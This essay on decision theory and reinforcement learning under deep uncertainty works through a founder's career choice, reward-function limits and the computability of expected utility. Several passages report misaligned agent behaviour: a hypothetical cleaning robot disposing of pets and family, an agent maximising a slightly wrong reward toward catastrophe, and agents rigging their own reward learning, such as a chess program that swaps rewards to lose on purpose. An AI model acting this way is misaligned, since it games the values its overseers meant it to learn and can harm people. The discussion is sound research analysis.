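The reply fails when an unforeseen event matters for a reason that the chosen quantity doesn't measure. The founder's best customers might turn out to be people who use her product to stalk their former partners. If she counts only money, this is a success, but she would have excluded such sales from her score if she had thought of them. So a row is missing and the scoring rule is also wrong. The reply can also fail if the quantity itself changes. A founder who counts money in a currency that later collapses will be poor despite a very high score.

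She could choose a broader quantity, such as how good her life is overall. This leaves out less, but she can't read it from her accounts, and she may not know how to judge it even when nothing surprising has happened.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar problem in the training of language models. Developers often collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model can then score any new answer. But an answer that solves a problem in a new way may be so unlike the reward model's training examples that its score means little. Lehman and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it with answers that are unusual but objectively correct.

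### Closed worlds and evolution

They argue more broadly that reinforcement learning rules out unforeseen events by assumption. Most of its methods assume a *closed world*, in which the agent's environment stays the same after training. These methods also treat each training run as separate from the others, although a real robot's motors wear down from one task to the next. Discounting gives distant disasters almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1,000 fifty steps ahead reduces the return by only about 5.

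Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, for example by randomly varying the training environment or by having the agent prepare for the worst case. Lehman and colleagues argue that a person still has to decide in advance what can vary and by how much. An agent that trains hard on the listed risks may become more fragile, because it has learned to rely on nothing else happening.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which works without calculating probabilities. Organisms vary, and each kind is in effect a bet on a way to survive. As organisms change, they create new situations for others, and those that can't cope die out. Lehman and colleagues call this "diversify-and-filter". Their example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread quickly in waters it had never encountered.

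Evolution is a good counterexample to the idea that coping well with the unknown requires calculating rewards first. But we hear about the mussels and not about the species that died in the tanks. Mainly life as a whole copes well, through a process in which many lineages fail. Lehman and colleagues count markets as another case of diversify-and-filter, and a market can keep producing successful companies while most founders lose. An individual founder can't use the method herself because she has only one bet. The paper offers an argument but no experiment in which a system built this way does better. One of its examples of fragile AI, the puzzle tests of the ARC Prize, is also weaker evidence now, given the scores newer models have reached.

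### Does the driving example still hold?

Lehman and colleagues also wrote in January 2025 that it was hard to imagine a self-driving system trained only in the United States driving successfully in Britain without further training. Human drivers regularly make this switch, if uncomfortably.

The closest public test went in the opposite direction, from Britain to America. The London company Wayve first tried its British model on American roads without retraining. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model reached its British standard after 500 hours of American data. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a later model that drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining. The company had no data from 14 per cent of those cities. But the model had trained on data from London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so its training data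 covered traffic on both sides of the road, and people supervised the drives. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reports that Wayve's American competitor Waymo also prepared for London by mapping the city's streets with safety drivers on board, and that its service there is not expected before 2027.

None of this is the test that Lehman and colleagues described, so it does not refute their claim. But if Wayve's figures are right, the gap between the two countries is much smaller than Lehman and colleagues suggested. Their example is also an odd choice for illustrating the unforeseeable, since any engineer could list driving on the left as a difference in advance.

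CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept entering construction zones, even after the company had made corrections following similar incidents in May. Roadworks are a familiar hazard, so these failures show that a system can handle a listed situation badly, not that the list was too short. CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over more than 400 million kilometres. If that is even roughly correct, an agent can do well on average in a world whose outcomes it can't fully list.

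### Could more data complete the list?

Some people think the founder's rows are missing only for lack of information, which computers will eventually supply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in 2018 that he saw no reason to expect limits on what AI can do, given enough data, and recommended replacing people with algorithms wherever possible.

The researchers who studied Knight's drafts disagree. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) grant that AI can help entrepreneurs predict, but argue that Knightian uncertainty involves four connected problems that limit this help: actor ignorance (entrepreneurs lack knowledge), practical indeterminism (the present doesn't settle the future), agentic novelty (people create new possibilities) and competitive recursion (competitors react to one another). They argue that these problems make parts of the future *computationally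 irreducible*, meaning that nobody can learn a process's outcome faster than by letting it run.

To illustrate competitive recursion, suppose the founder and a rival both buy the same forecasting program, and it predicts that the market has room for exactly one more company. If both enter, both lose money. If each expects the other to enter and stays out, neither takes the opportunity. More data about customers wouldn't help, because each needs to know the other's decision, which depends on the forecast.

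In a commentary on the article, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) argue that the concept of Knightian uncertainty needs revision. One reason to agree is that whether an outcome can be listed always depends on who is listing. A founder may be surprised by a patent claim that a patent lawyer would find routine, and a program that has read the histories of a million companies could warn the founder about it in seconds. More data turns deep uncertainty into something closer to risk when outcomes are forgotten or unfamiliar, but it helps much less when they depend on an idea nobody has had.

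Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, doubt that AI will have such ideas. They argue that AI predicts from past data and so tends to imitate, while people can hold a belief that the data don't yet support and run experiments to produce new data. They call this gap between belief and data a *data-belief asymmetry*. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight, which inventors pursued before anyone had evidence that it would work.

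Their account of AI relies largely on language models from around 2024, which learned to predict the next word in a text. It fits less well with newer systems that explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and test them, although a small game is much easier to experiment on than a market. People's ability to go beyond the data also doesn't give them a forecast. Some inventors were as sure of machines that never flew as others were of aircraft that did, and few of the inventions in Åstebro's Canadian sample reached the market. A founder with a good theory of her business knows which experiment to try next, and that experiment may add a row to her table. She still has to find out what the other missing rows are, and she has time for very few experiments before Friday.

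## Outcomes whose worth is not known in advance

Even with a complete list of outcomes and sound probabilities, the founder can't rank the venture against the job unless she knows whether running a large company would be worth more than 1,600 to her. She has never lived that life, so she is uncertain about her reward function as well as about what will happen.

### Experiences that teach what they are worth

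The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that many of life's largest decisions have this gap. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of an unfamiliar food. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about or what it is like to be her. Paul thinks having a first child is both.

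People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that they can't know this beforehand, so a choice based on such projections isn't rational, whether they choose to have a child or to remain childless.

The conclusion is close to Glukhov's first premise, but the reason is different. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains the reason using Vegemite, a salty spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite may know exactly what will happen if she orders it, but still have no way of knowing her own utility for eating it.

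The founder's job may raise the same difficulty. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) lists starting a new job, moving to a new city and starting college as ordinary transformative experiences.

*How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting* presents Paul as claiming that a prospective parent can't determine the values with any accuracy at all. The founder seems to know more than that. She has worked long hours and worried about money before, and what a founder's life feels like is only one of its features. Suppose the features she can judge now, such as paying off her debts, are worth 900, and the feel of the life would add between −400 and 600. The total is then at most 1,500, so she should take the job without finding out more.

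*Rational transformative decision-making* contrasts this kind of reply with Paul's claim that the value of what an experience is like can always "swamp" the other values at stake. If the founder can't rule out that the feel of the life would add 800, the known features no longer settle the decision. The article proposes that someone who wants the transformative outcome can use what she knows from earlier decisions to control the swamping. This would help the founder a little, but most people have made only a few such decisions.

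### Averaging over possible utilities

Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that an agent can treat ignorance of her own utilities like any other ignorance, which Pettigrew calls the Fine-Graining Response. The founder splits the outcome "it grows large" into several outcomes that differ in how good the life turns out to be for her, and gives each a probability.

| Life at the large company | Probability | Worth |
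|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 0.60 | 500 |
| Good | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| Better than anything she has known | 0.10 | 6,000 |

The average is 1,500, which makes the venture worth 20 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 95, so she takes the job. If she moves a probability of 0.02 from the first row to the last, the average becomes 1,610 and the venture is worth 100.5. The reply therefore lets her calculate an answer, but it replaces an unknown worth with unknown probabilities, and small changes in those probabilities can reverse her choice.

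The founder could get better probabilities by asking people who have run large companies. Paul's answer, which Pettigrew calls the Authenticity Reply, is roughly that someone who bases a major personal choice on other people's reports is no longer choosing from her own view of her future. That may be a loss, but it doesn't make averaging irrational. The founder already uses other people's results to estimate her chance of failure.

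A bigger problem with the reports is that running a company may have changed the preferences of the people who give them, and they judge the life by the preferences they have now.

### Preferences that change

Pettigrew's Fine-Graining Response deals with not knowing what an experience is like, but not with which preferences should count if the experience changes them. According to *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), standard decision theory provides no guidance on this. It seems right to use one's present utilities in some cases, one's future utilities in others, and both in still others. For example, someone who shops after a heavy meal should buy food for tomorrow's appetite, but someone who expects to want to drive home after several drinks should follow her present preference and leave the car behind.

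*Making transformative decisions* discusses a second proposal of Pettigrew's, the Aggregate Utility Solution, which combines the utilities of a person's different selves. Suppose the founder now cares only about money, as in her original table, but may come to care only about independence. On a scale for independence, the job scores 20, and the venture scores 40 if it fails, 90 if it survives as a small firm and 100 if it grows large. The venture's expected score is

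0.70 × 40 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 100 = 55.5

Let *p* be the probability that she comes to care about independence, and assume that it is the same whichever option she takes. If she adds the two scales as they stand, the venture wins when

70(1 − *p*) + 55.5*p* > 100(1 − *p*) + 20*p*

which means that *p* must be above 30/65.5, or about 0.46. The same formula applies if she is sure that she will change and gives her future preferences a weight of *p*.

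Multiplying every score on the second scale by ten gives the job 200 and the venture 555. The new scores represent the same preferences about independence, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But the venture is now the better choice when *p* is above 30/385, or about 0.08. A founder with a *p* of 0.25 would take the job before the rescaling and start the company after it.

The zero of the scale is also arbitrary, but here it doesn't affect which option ranks higher, because adding 50 to every independence score raises both options by 50*p*. The zero can change the ranking if her choice affects what she comes to value. Suppose the venture would certainly make her care about independence, while the job would leave her caring about money. The job then scores 100 and the venture 55.5. With 50 added to the independence scale, the venture scores 105.5 and ranks above the job.

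She could try to make the scales comparable by giving the worst outcome on each a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. The venture is then the better choice if *p* is above about 0.06. Or she could choose units that make the gap between the job and the venture equally large on both scales, which puts the threshold at 0.50. Both methods treat the two scales alike in some way, and she can't determine which to use from her preferences about money and about independence.

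She needs preferences that connect the scales, such as whether she would rather care about money and own a small firm or care about independence and have the job. If she could answer enough questions like this, including some about gambles, a single utility function would cover both kinds of future. But to answer them, she would have to compare herself with someone she has never been.

*The value of risk in transformative experience* raises a further objection to the standard method of measuring utility with lotteries. The method assigns values to sure outcomes, but risk is part of what makes some transformative experiences valuable. The founder might be proud of a large company that could have failed, and feel little about one whose success an uncle had guaranteed. If so, a theorist who asks how she values a large company "for certain" is asking about a different outcome from the one she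 would be proud of.

So uncertainty about worth doesn't by itself stop an agent from calculating an expected reward. But the founder can average over her possible reward functions only if they share a unit. If her choice affects which one she ends up with, they must also share a zero point.

### Several objectives at once

The problem of units can arise without uncertainty, because the founder may care about both money and independence. Glukhov's example is a kitchen robot. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory and some social skill. Glukhov answers that it could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the pets, the children and their parents. A designer would have to add constraints and recheck them whenever the family got a new pet or had another child.

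Even a harmless robot has to make trade-offs between objectives when time is short, and Glukhov thinks these trade-offs will probably have to come from outside the robot. This is a good argument against very simple rewards but a weaker one against reward functions in general, since a designer could write the constraints and trade-offs into the function.

Other critics doubt that one number can do this job. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) report in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that Vamplew and co-authors argued against Silver and colleagues that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour, and that they prefer a separate reward for each objective. Separate rewards also make it easier to change priorities. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car that has learned about speed, comfort and fuel separately can give fuel more weight at once, while one that has learned only from a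 fixed sum of the three has to learn again.

An agent with separate rewards still needs a rule for combining them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward, one that depends only on the present situation and action, can replace this rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, it therefore can't replace a rule that ranks the objectives by priority, maximises the lowest-scoring objective, or sets a minimum for one of them.

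Suppose an agent can collect one unit of either of two rewards at each step and wants to make the smaller total as large as possible. It should choose whichever reward it has collected less of so far, but a Markov reward does not depend on the past.

Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank all ways of acting correctly, including bad ones. If a designer only wants one particular way of acting to rank highest, there is always a Markov reward that achieves this, as long as that way of acting doesn't involve chance or depend on the past. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that learning systems in complex environments often don't find the best behaviour, so the ranking of the others matters.

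The founder's expected scores show how the rules differ. The job has 100 for money and 20 for independence, and the venture has 70 and 55.5. (Her independence has nothing to do with the independence axiom, which concerns mixing options with a common third one.)

| Rule | Her choice | Her choice if the independence scale is ten times larger | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, with a weight of 0.7 on money and 0.3 on independence | Job | Venture | None |
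| Maximise money and use independence only to break ties | Job | Job | Continuity |
| Maximise money among options that reach 40 for independence (400 on the larger scale) | Venture | Venture | Independence axiom and continuity |
| Maximise the lower of the two scores | Venture | Job | Independence axiom |
| Prefer an option only if it is better on both scores | No preference | No preference | Completeness |

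The second rule is *lexicographic*. It ranks options by the first objective and uses later ones only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. It avoids the problem of units because it never trades one objective against another. Shakerinava and colleagues studied a case in which one outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every possible gain. The agent's utility then has two parts. The agent first compares options by their probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and considers the expected utility of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal.

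Suppose the founder treats the loss of her parents' house this way. If the venture has a one in a million chance of causing that loss and the job has none, she must take the job, no matter how much a large company would be worth. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are impossible, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

They also show that giving up continuity alone causes fewer problems than giving up the independence axiom as well. In finite problems with discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a plan that is best from every starting point and doesn't rely on chance, but an agent with a constraint may not. Suppose the founder needs an expected 40 for independence. Choosing the venture outright gives her 70 for money. If she instead draws lots, with a 43 per cent chance of taking the job, she can expect about 83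 for money and still just meet her minimum.

Her constraint violates the independence axiom too. She prefers the venture to the job because only the venture reaches the minimum of 40 for independence. Suppose either choice comes with a 50 per cent chance that she ends up doing odd jobs instead, which scores 0 for money and 100 for independence. The job then has expected scores of 50 for money and 60 for independence, and the venture has 35 and 77.75. Both now reach the minimum, so she prefers the job.

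Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals like this, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit. They accept that several drives don't rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula could combine them. Their argument against completeness is less convincing as a claim about individual agents. They point out that evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. But no animal has to choose which of these to be, whereas the founder has to choose between two lives.

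Skalse and Abate found limits on what a reward can represent, even for an agent with one objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent cautious attitudes to risk. A founder might, for example, prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An economist would normally describe her with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can reshape returns this way across all possible histories; it can only shift or rescale them. A designer can get around this limit in some environments, but needs to know them well.

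The same is true of goals about what remains possible. The founder might want to always be able to return to paid work, whether or not she ever does. In any environment she fully understands, some ordinary reward expresses this goal, but no single reward does so in every environment. To score her steps in advance, she would have to know which ones employers would hold against her.

These results support Glukhov's doubts about a single reward function more than his premise about advance knowledge. A founder who ranks safety above money knows what she wants, even though no single number can represent it.

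### Agents that learn what to value

The learning agents described earlier receive a reward and find out how to get more of it. A designer can also build an agent that doesn't know which reward function is correct and must learn this, usually from people. The designer then doesn't have to write down in advance everything people want.

The alternative is to give the agent a fixed approximation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that doesn't know people's true reward function and maximises an approximate one instead. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind does much worse than one that acts at random. In the situations they consider, almost all outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, so an agent that skilfully maximises a slightly wrong reward function is likely to reach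 one of those outcomes. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want, or limit the agent's abilities. The result depends on its conditions, which include that the agent knows its environment and never revises its objective.

An agent that keeps learning its objective has a different problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value. The first parent he asks says "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that answer as his reward function. Banking is easier, so he gets a reward of 10 if he values banking and only 1 if he values medicine.

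Suppose he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". If he maximises the reward function he ends up with, he asks his mother. He would ask her even if doing so lowered his reward by 1 on both reward functions, because 9 is more than 1. But a person who already valued either career would think this choice worse than asking his father. He has learned nothing from his mother, since he knew her answer, and has chosen the values that are easiest to satisfy.

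Armstrong and colleagues give two conditions that restrict such steering:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the correct reward function, or its probabilities, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts.

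In the example above, the child can make the average entirely "banker" or entirely "doctor" by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the average is half "banker" and half "doctor" whichever parent he asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because if the parents disagree, his values depend on which one he asked. If he knows that his parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them is real learning.

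The first condition also deals with the arbitrary zero that troubled the founder. If a theorist adds 10 to every reward for being a doctor, the child whose parents are certain to disagree switches to asking his father, because that is now worth 11 and asking his mother is worth 10. When the process is unriggable, the same change adds 5 to the value of asking either parent, so it doesn't affect his choice. The arbitrary unit remains a problem, because even an agent with an unriggable process has to average the two reward functions.

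Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps. The program still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

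They also tested the career example on a small grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. The ordinary agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks, then adopts the first answer it hears. The other agent uses whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

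| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

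In the second case, the ordinary agent gives itself a score of 4.9 by remaining formally uncertain. The grid has only twelve squares, so the tests show that steering can benefit the agent, but not how often it would happen in a larger system.

The second agent illustrates a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to specify a good deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, Armstrong and colleagues expect that the process will almost certainly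 be riggable.

An agent can therefore start without knowing its reward function, but it needs a rule for recognising the right one. The rule doesn't have to specify what any outcome is worth, so the agent needs less than Glukhov's first premise requires.

The founder can follow such a rule if there is already a fact about which life would suit her. She can then try to find out by asking several old friends, as long as she doesn't pick only those who will tell her to start the company. But if the venture would make her value independence and the job would make her value money, there is no such fact for her friends to report. She could instead choose according to what she would value if she took neither option, much as Armstrong's second agent does. That would probably commit her to her present preference for money, even if three years of running a company would give her good reasons to change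 her mind.

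## Whether expected reward can be computed when everything is specified

Glukhov's first premise requires the agent to compute its reward function beforehand. If the founder trusts her original table, this is easy, because she only has to do three multiplications and add the results to get the venture's 70. But in larger problems, an agent can know every outcome, its probability and its worth, and still be unable to compute the expected reward. The weighted sum may have no value, there may be no algorithm that computes it, or the algorithm may need more time than the agent has.

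### Sums that have no value

Imagine a venture with an endless list of outcomes, where outcome number *n* has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of 3ⁿ. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They add up to 1, so the list is complete. The expected utility is

(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) + (1/8 × 27) + … = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …

Each term is 1.5 times the one before, so the total grows past any number. If the founder calls the venture infinitely good, she must say the same of a one in a billion chance of it, so she can't rank the venture above that tiny chance. If every other outcome were a loss, with utilities of −3, 9, −27 and so on, the running total would swing more and more widely (−1.5, 0.75, −2.63, 2.44), and she couldn't even call it infinite.

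This problem arises under plain risk, since she knows every number. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that an agent that considers enough possibilities can't avoid the problem unless its utilities are bounded, even though few real ventures have payoffs like these. His agent sends a number to an unknown environment, receives a number back and assigns a utility to it. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule the environment might be following, given the results so far. These probabilities can be tiny, as long as a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each one.

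The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. List all computer programs, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs eventually outputs. Short programs can output enormous numbers, and *B*(*n*) overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each of these record outputs, construct a rule that reproduces all the agent's past results and then, for the new input, returns something whose utility is at least as large as the record, as a gain or a loss.
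3. The probability of each such rule has a computable lower bound, so infinitely often the utility is large enough to make up for the small probability.
4. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and it can't converge.

A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, so for this kind of agent, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded. More experience doesn't make the expectations of an unbounded function converge, because even after a thousand tests, some rules agree with all of them and then predict something enormous.

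de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If utility has no upper limit that applies to the agent's possible futures, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. He suggests considering fewer environments, using an uncomputable utility function, or letting utility depend on more than the agent's perceptions, but thinks that the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

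Bounding utility guarantees a finite expected utility, but the agent's choice can depend on the bound. If the founder caps utility at 243, the endless venture has an expected utility of about 27, so she takes a job worth 100 instead. If she caps it at 59,049, the venture's expected utility is about 228, so she chooses the venture.

The theorem shows a drawback of responding to deep uncertainty by covering every computable possibility with a single probability assignment. A founder who considers only three outcomes avoids this drawback, but she leaves out everything she hasn't thought of.

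### Values that no algorithm finds

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent called *AIXI* in 2000. AIXI gives a weight to every environment in a class that includes all the computable ones, and simpler environments get more weight. It revises the weights as it learns and chooses the action with the highest expected return. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factors applied to them have a finite sum, so its expected return is always finite.

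Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm computes its choices. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far it is from being computable. They call something *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the correct one, even though the program can't tell how close it has come. Their results for an endless future with discounted rewards include:

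| Agent | Choosing a nearly best action | Choosing an exactly best action |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows the environment's probabilities | Computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, with a revised definition of value | Limit computable but not computable | Not computable |
| AIXI, with the original definition of value | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

The negative results assume a particular choice of the programming language that AIXI uses to describe environments.

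Exact choices are hard partly because of ties. Suppose the founder's computer calculates the venture's value ever more precisely, first placing it between 99 and 101, then between 99.9 and 100.1. If the true value is exactly 100, the same as the job's, she will never learn this, because a small difference could always appear later. An agent that accepts a nearly best action avoids this problem. If the founder doesn't mind losing up to 1, she can stop after the first result and take either option. Ties can occur even under plain risk.

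An agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly best action. Because AIXI doesn't know its environment, it can only converge on such an action and can't tell when it has found one. Deep uncertainty therefore makes the calculation harder in principle in this case.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's class of environments includes programs that produce some observations, say ten, and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than the probability of the history so far.

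Under the revised definition, AIXI receives no further reward in the missing cases, as if it had died. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider agents that assign a utility to each whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up rewards. If a missing continuation means death, such an agent also needs utilities for histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat the gap as ignorance. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, which gives the agent a set of probabilities. They evaluate utilities with a *Choquet integral*, which for utilities of 0 or more is

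∫ ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*, from *b* = 0 upwards

where ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the probability the hypothesis guarantees for getting a utility of at least *b*.

Suppose an investor guarantees that the founder's company will at least survive as a small firm. The only outcomes are then 80 and 1,000. A forecasting program gives the small firm a probability of 0.55 and the large company 0.05, and never assigns the other 0.40. The founder is certain to get at least 80, so the part of the integral from 0 to 80 counts in full. Only a large company takes her from 80 to 1,000, so that part counts with a weight of 0.05:

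80 × 1 + 920 × 0.05 = 126

She would get the same answer by giving all the missing probability to the small firm, since 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 1,000 is also 126. For hypotheses of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility over the set, so the agent is following the maxmin rule. Other treatments of the gap give different values:

| What she does with the missing 0.40 | Value of the venture | Her choice if the job is worth 100 |
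|---|---|---|
| Counts it as an outcome worth 0 | 94 | Job |
| Gives it to the worst possible outcome (Choquet) | 126 | Venture |
| Ignores it and scales up the other probabilities | 157 | Venture |

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one earns 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent before it gets the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. If the steps lost to death are worth nothing, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The Choquet integral instead gives each lost step the lowest available reward, which is 1, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it. This kind of pessimism therefore doesn't protect the agent from death if its list of possible futures doesn't include death.

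Treating the gap as ignorance makes the value easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter assume that utilities are never negative, that a program can approximate them from below, and that they are *continuous*, meaning that events in the distant future make little difference. A program can then also approximate the best Choquet value from below. Suppose its successive lower bounds on the venture's value are 60, 85 and 96. If the true value is above 100, the founder will eventually see a bound above 100 and can turn down the job. If it is 97, she could wait forever without learning that the bounds won't pass 100. When the gap is treated as death, even this one-sided method can fail, for example if rewards can be negative.

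Wyeth and Hutter point out that their result doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable version of AIXI, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They require continuity because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/*t* by acting for the first time on day *t*, and nothing if it never acts, it always does better by waiting one more day.

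### Preferences that depend on an unsolved problem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences, which seems to spare the agent these calculations. But *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) shows that the theorem fails in *constructive* mathematics, where a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. A constructive proof can't assume that a statement is either true or false without establishing which. The usual proof does this by assuming that the agent either prefers some option to another or is indifferent between all of them.

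In Prasad's counterexample, an agent will prefer the first of two prizes if mathematicians prove a certain conjecture, and the second if they refute it. While the conjecture is open, she can't compare the prizes, but she isn't indifferent between them either. Her preferences satisfy constructive versions of the usual axioms, yet no utility function of the required kind represents them at every stage of knowledge.

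Prasad repairs the theorem by adding an assumption, *minimal comparability*. Roughly, the agent must be able to establish that she is indifferent between all options, or name two of which she prefers one. The founder meets this condition because she prefers a large company to a failed one whatever mathematicians discover. If her product were an encryption system whose security depended on the conjecture, she still might be unable to compare the venture with the job, and the repaired theorem would then leave them unranked.

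She lacks a proof here, so her difficulty is neither risk nor ignorance of how the world works. A Bayesian would tell her to give the conjecture a probability. Prasad leaves it to other work to determine whether stages of mathematical knowledge can serve as Savage's states.

Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent doesn't need a computable utility function. In his example, pushing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads a history day by day can output 10 when it reaches the push. If there is no push, the program can never output −10, because a push could still come on a later day, so no program computes this simple utility function.

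The agent can still form and revise expectations about events. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days without a push, the figures are 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate these figures without evaluating an entire history.

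A reviewer of the essay doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and questions how often their expected values would be computable. The example shows that computing expected utilities doesn't always require computing the utility function first, contrary to a literal reading of Glukhov's premise. But its probabilities are unusually simple, so it doesn't show how often this is possible.

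### Plans that take too long to find

In the founder's table, the venture is one choice, but in practice she would make new decisions every month. Suppose she chooses one of four actions each month for 36 months. The market is always in one of ten conditions, and she knows how each action changes the market's chances of moving from one condition to another.

If she can see the market's condition, she can start with the last month and work backwards, finding the best action for each condition. Each month, she compares four actions in each of ten conditions and considers ten possible next conditions for each action. Over 36 months, this takes about 4 × 10 × 10 × 36 = 14,400 steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that for problems of this type, the work grows only polynomially with the number of conditions and actions.

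Now suppose that each month she sees only one of five possible sales signals, which is imperfect evidence of the market's condition. Computer scientists call this a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The best action may depend on everything she has done and seen. Four actions and five signals give 20 combinations a month, so 36 months give 20³⁶, or about 7 × 10⁴⁶, possible histories. She could instead track the probability of each condition, but these probabilities can take infinitely many values, and a grid fine enough to approximate them well can become just as unmanageable.

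A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, but every method has limits. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) cites a proof that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, even if the chances of moving between conditions never change. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists think that some of these problems have no fast algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

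Approximating the best plan can be hard too. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a fixed percentage of the best one, unless every PSPACE problem can also be solved in polynomial time. For some versions of the problem with an endless future, no algorithm can guarantee this, however long it runs. But these are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing methods may find good plans quickly for many real problems.

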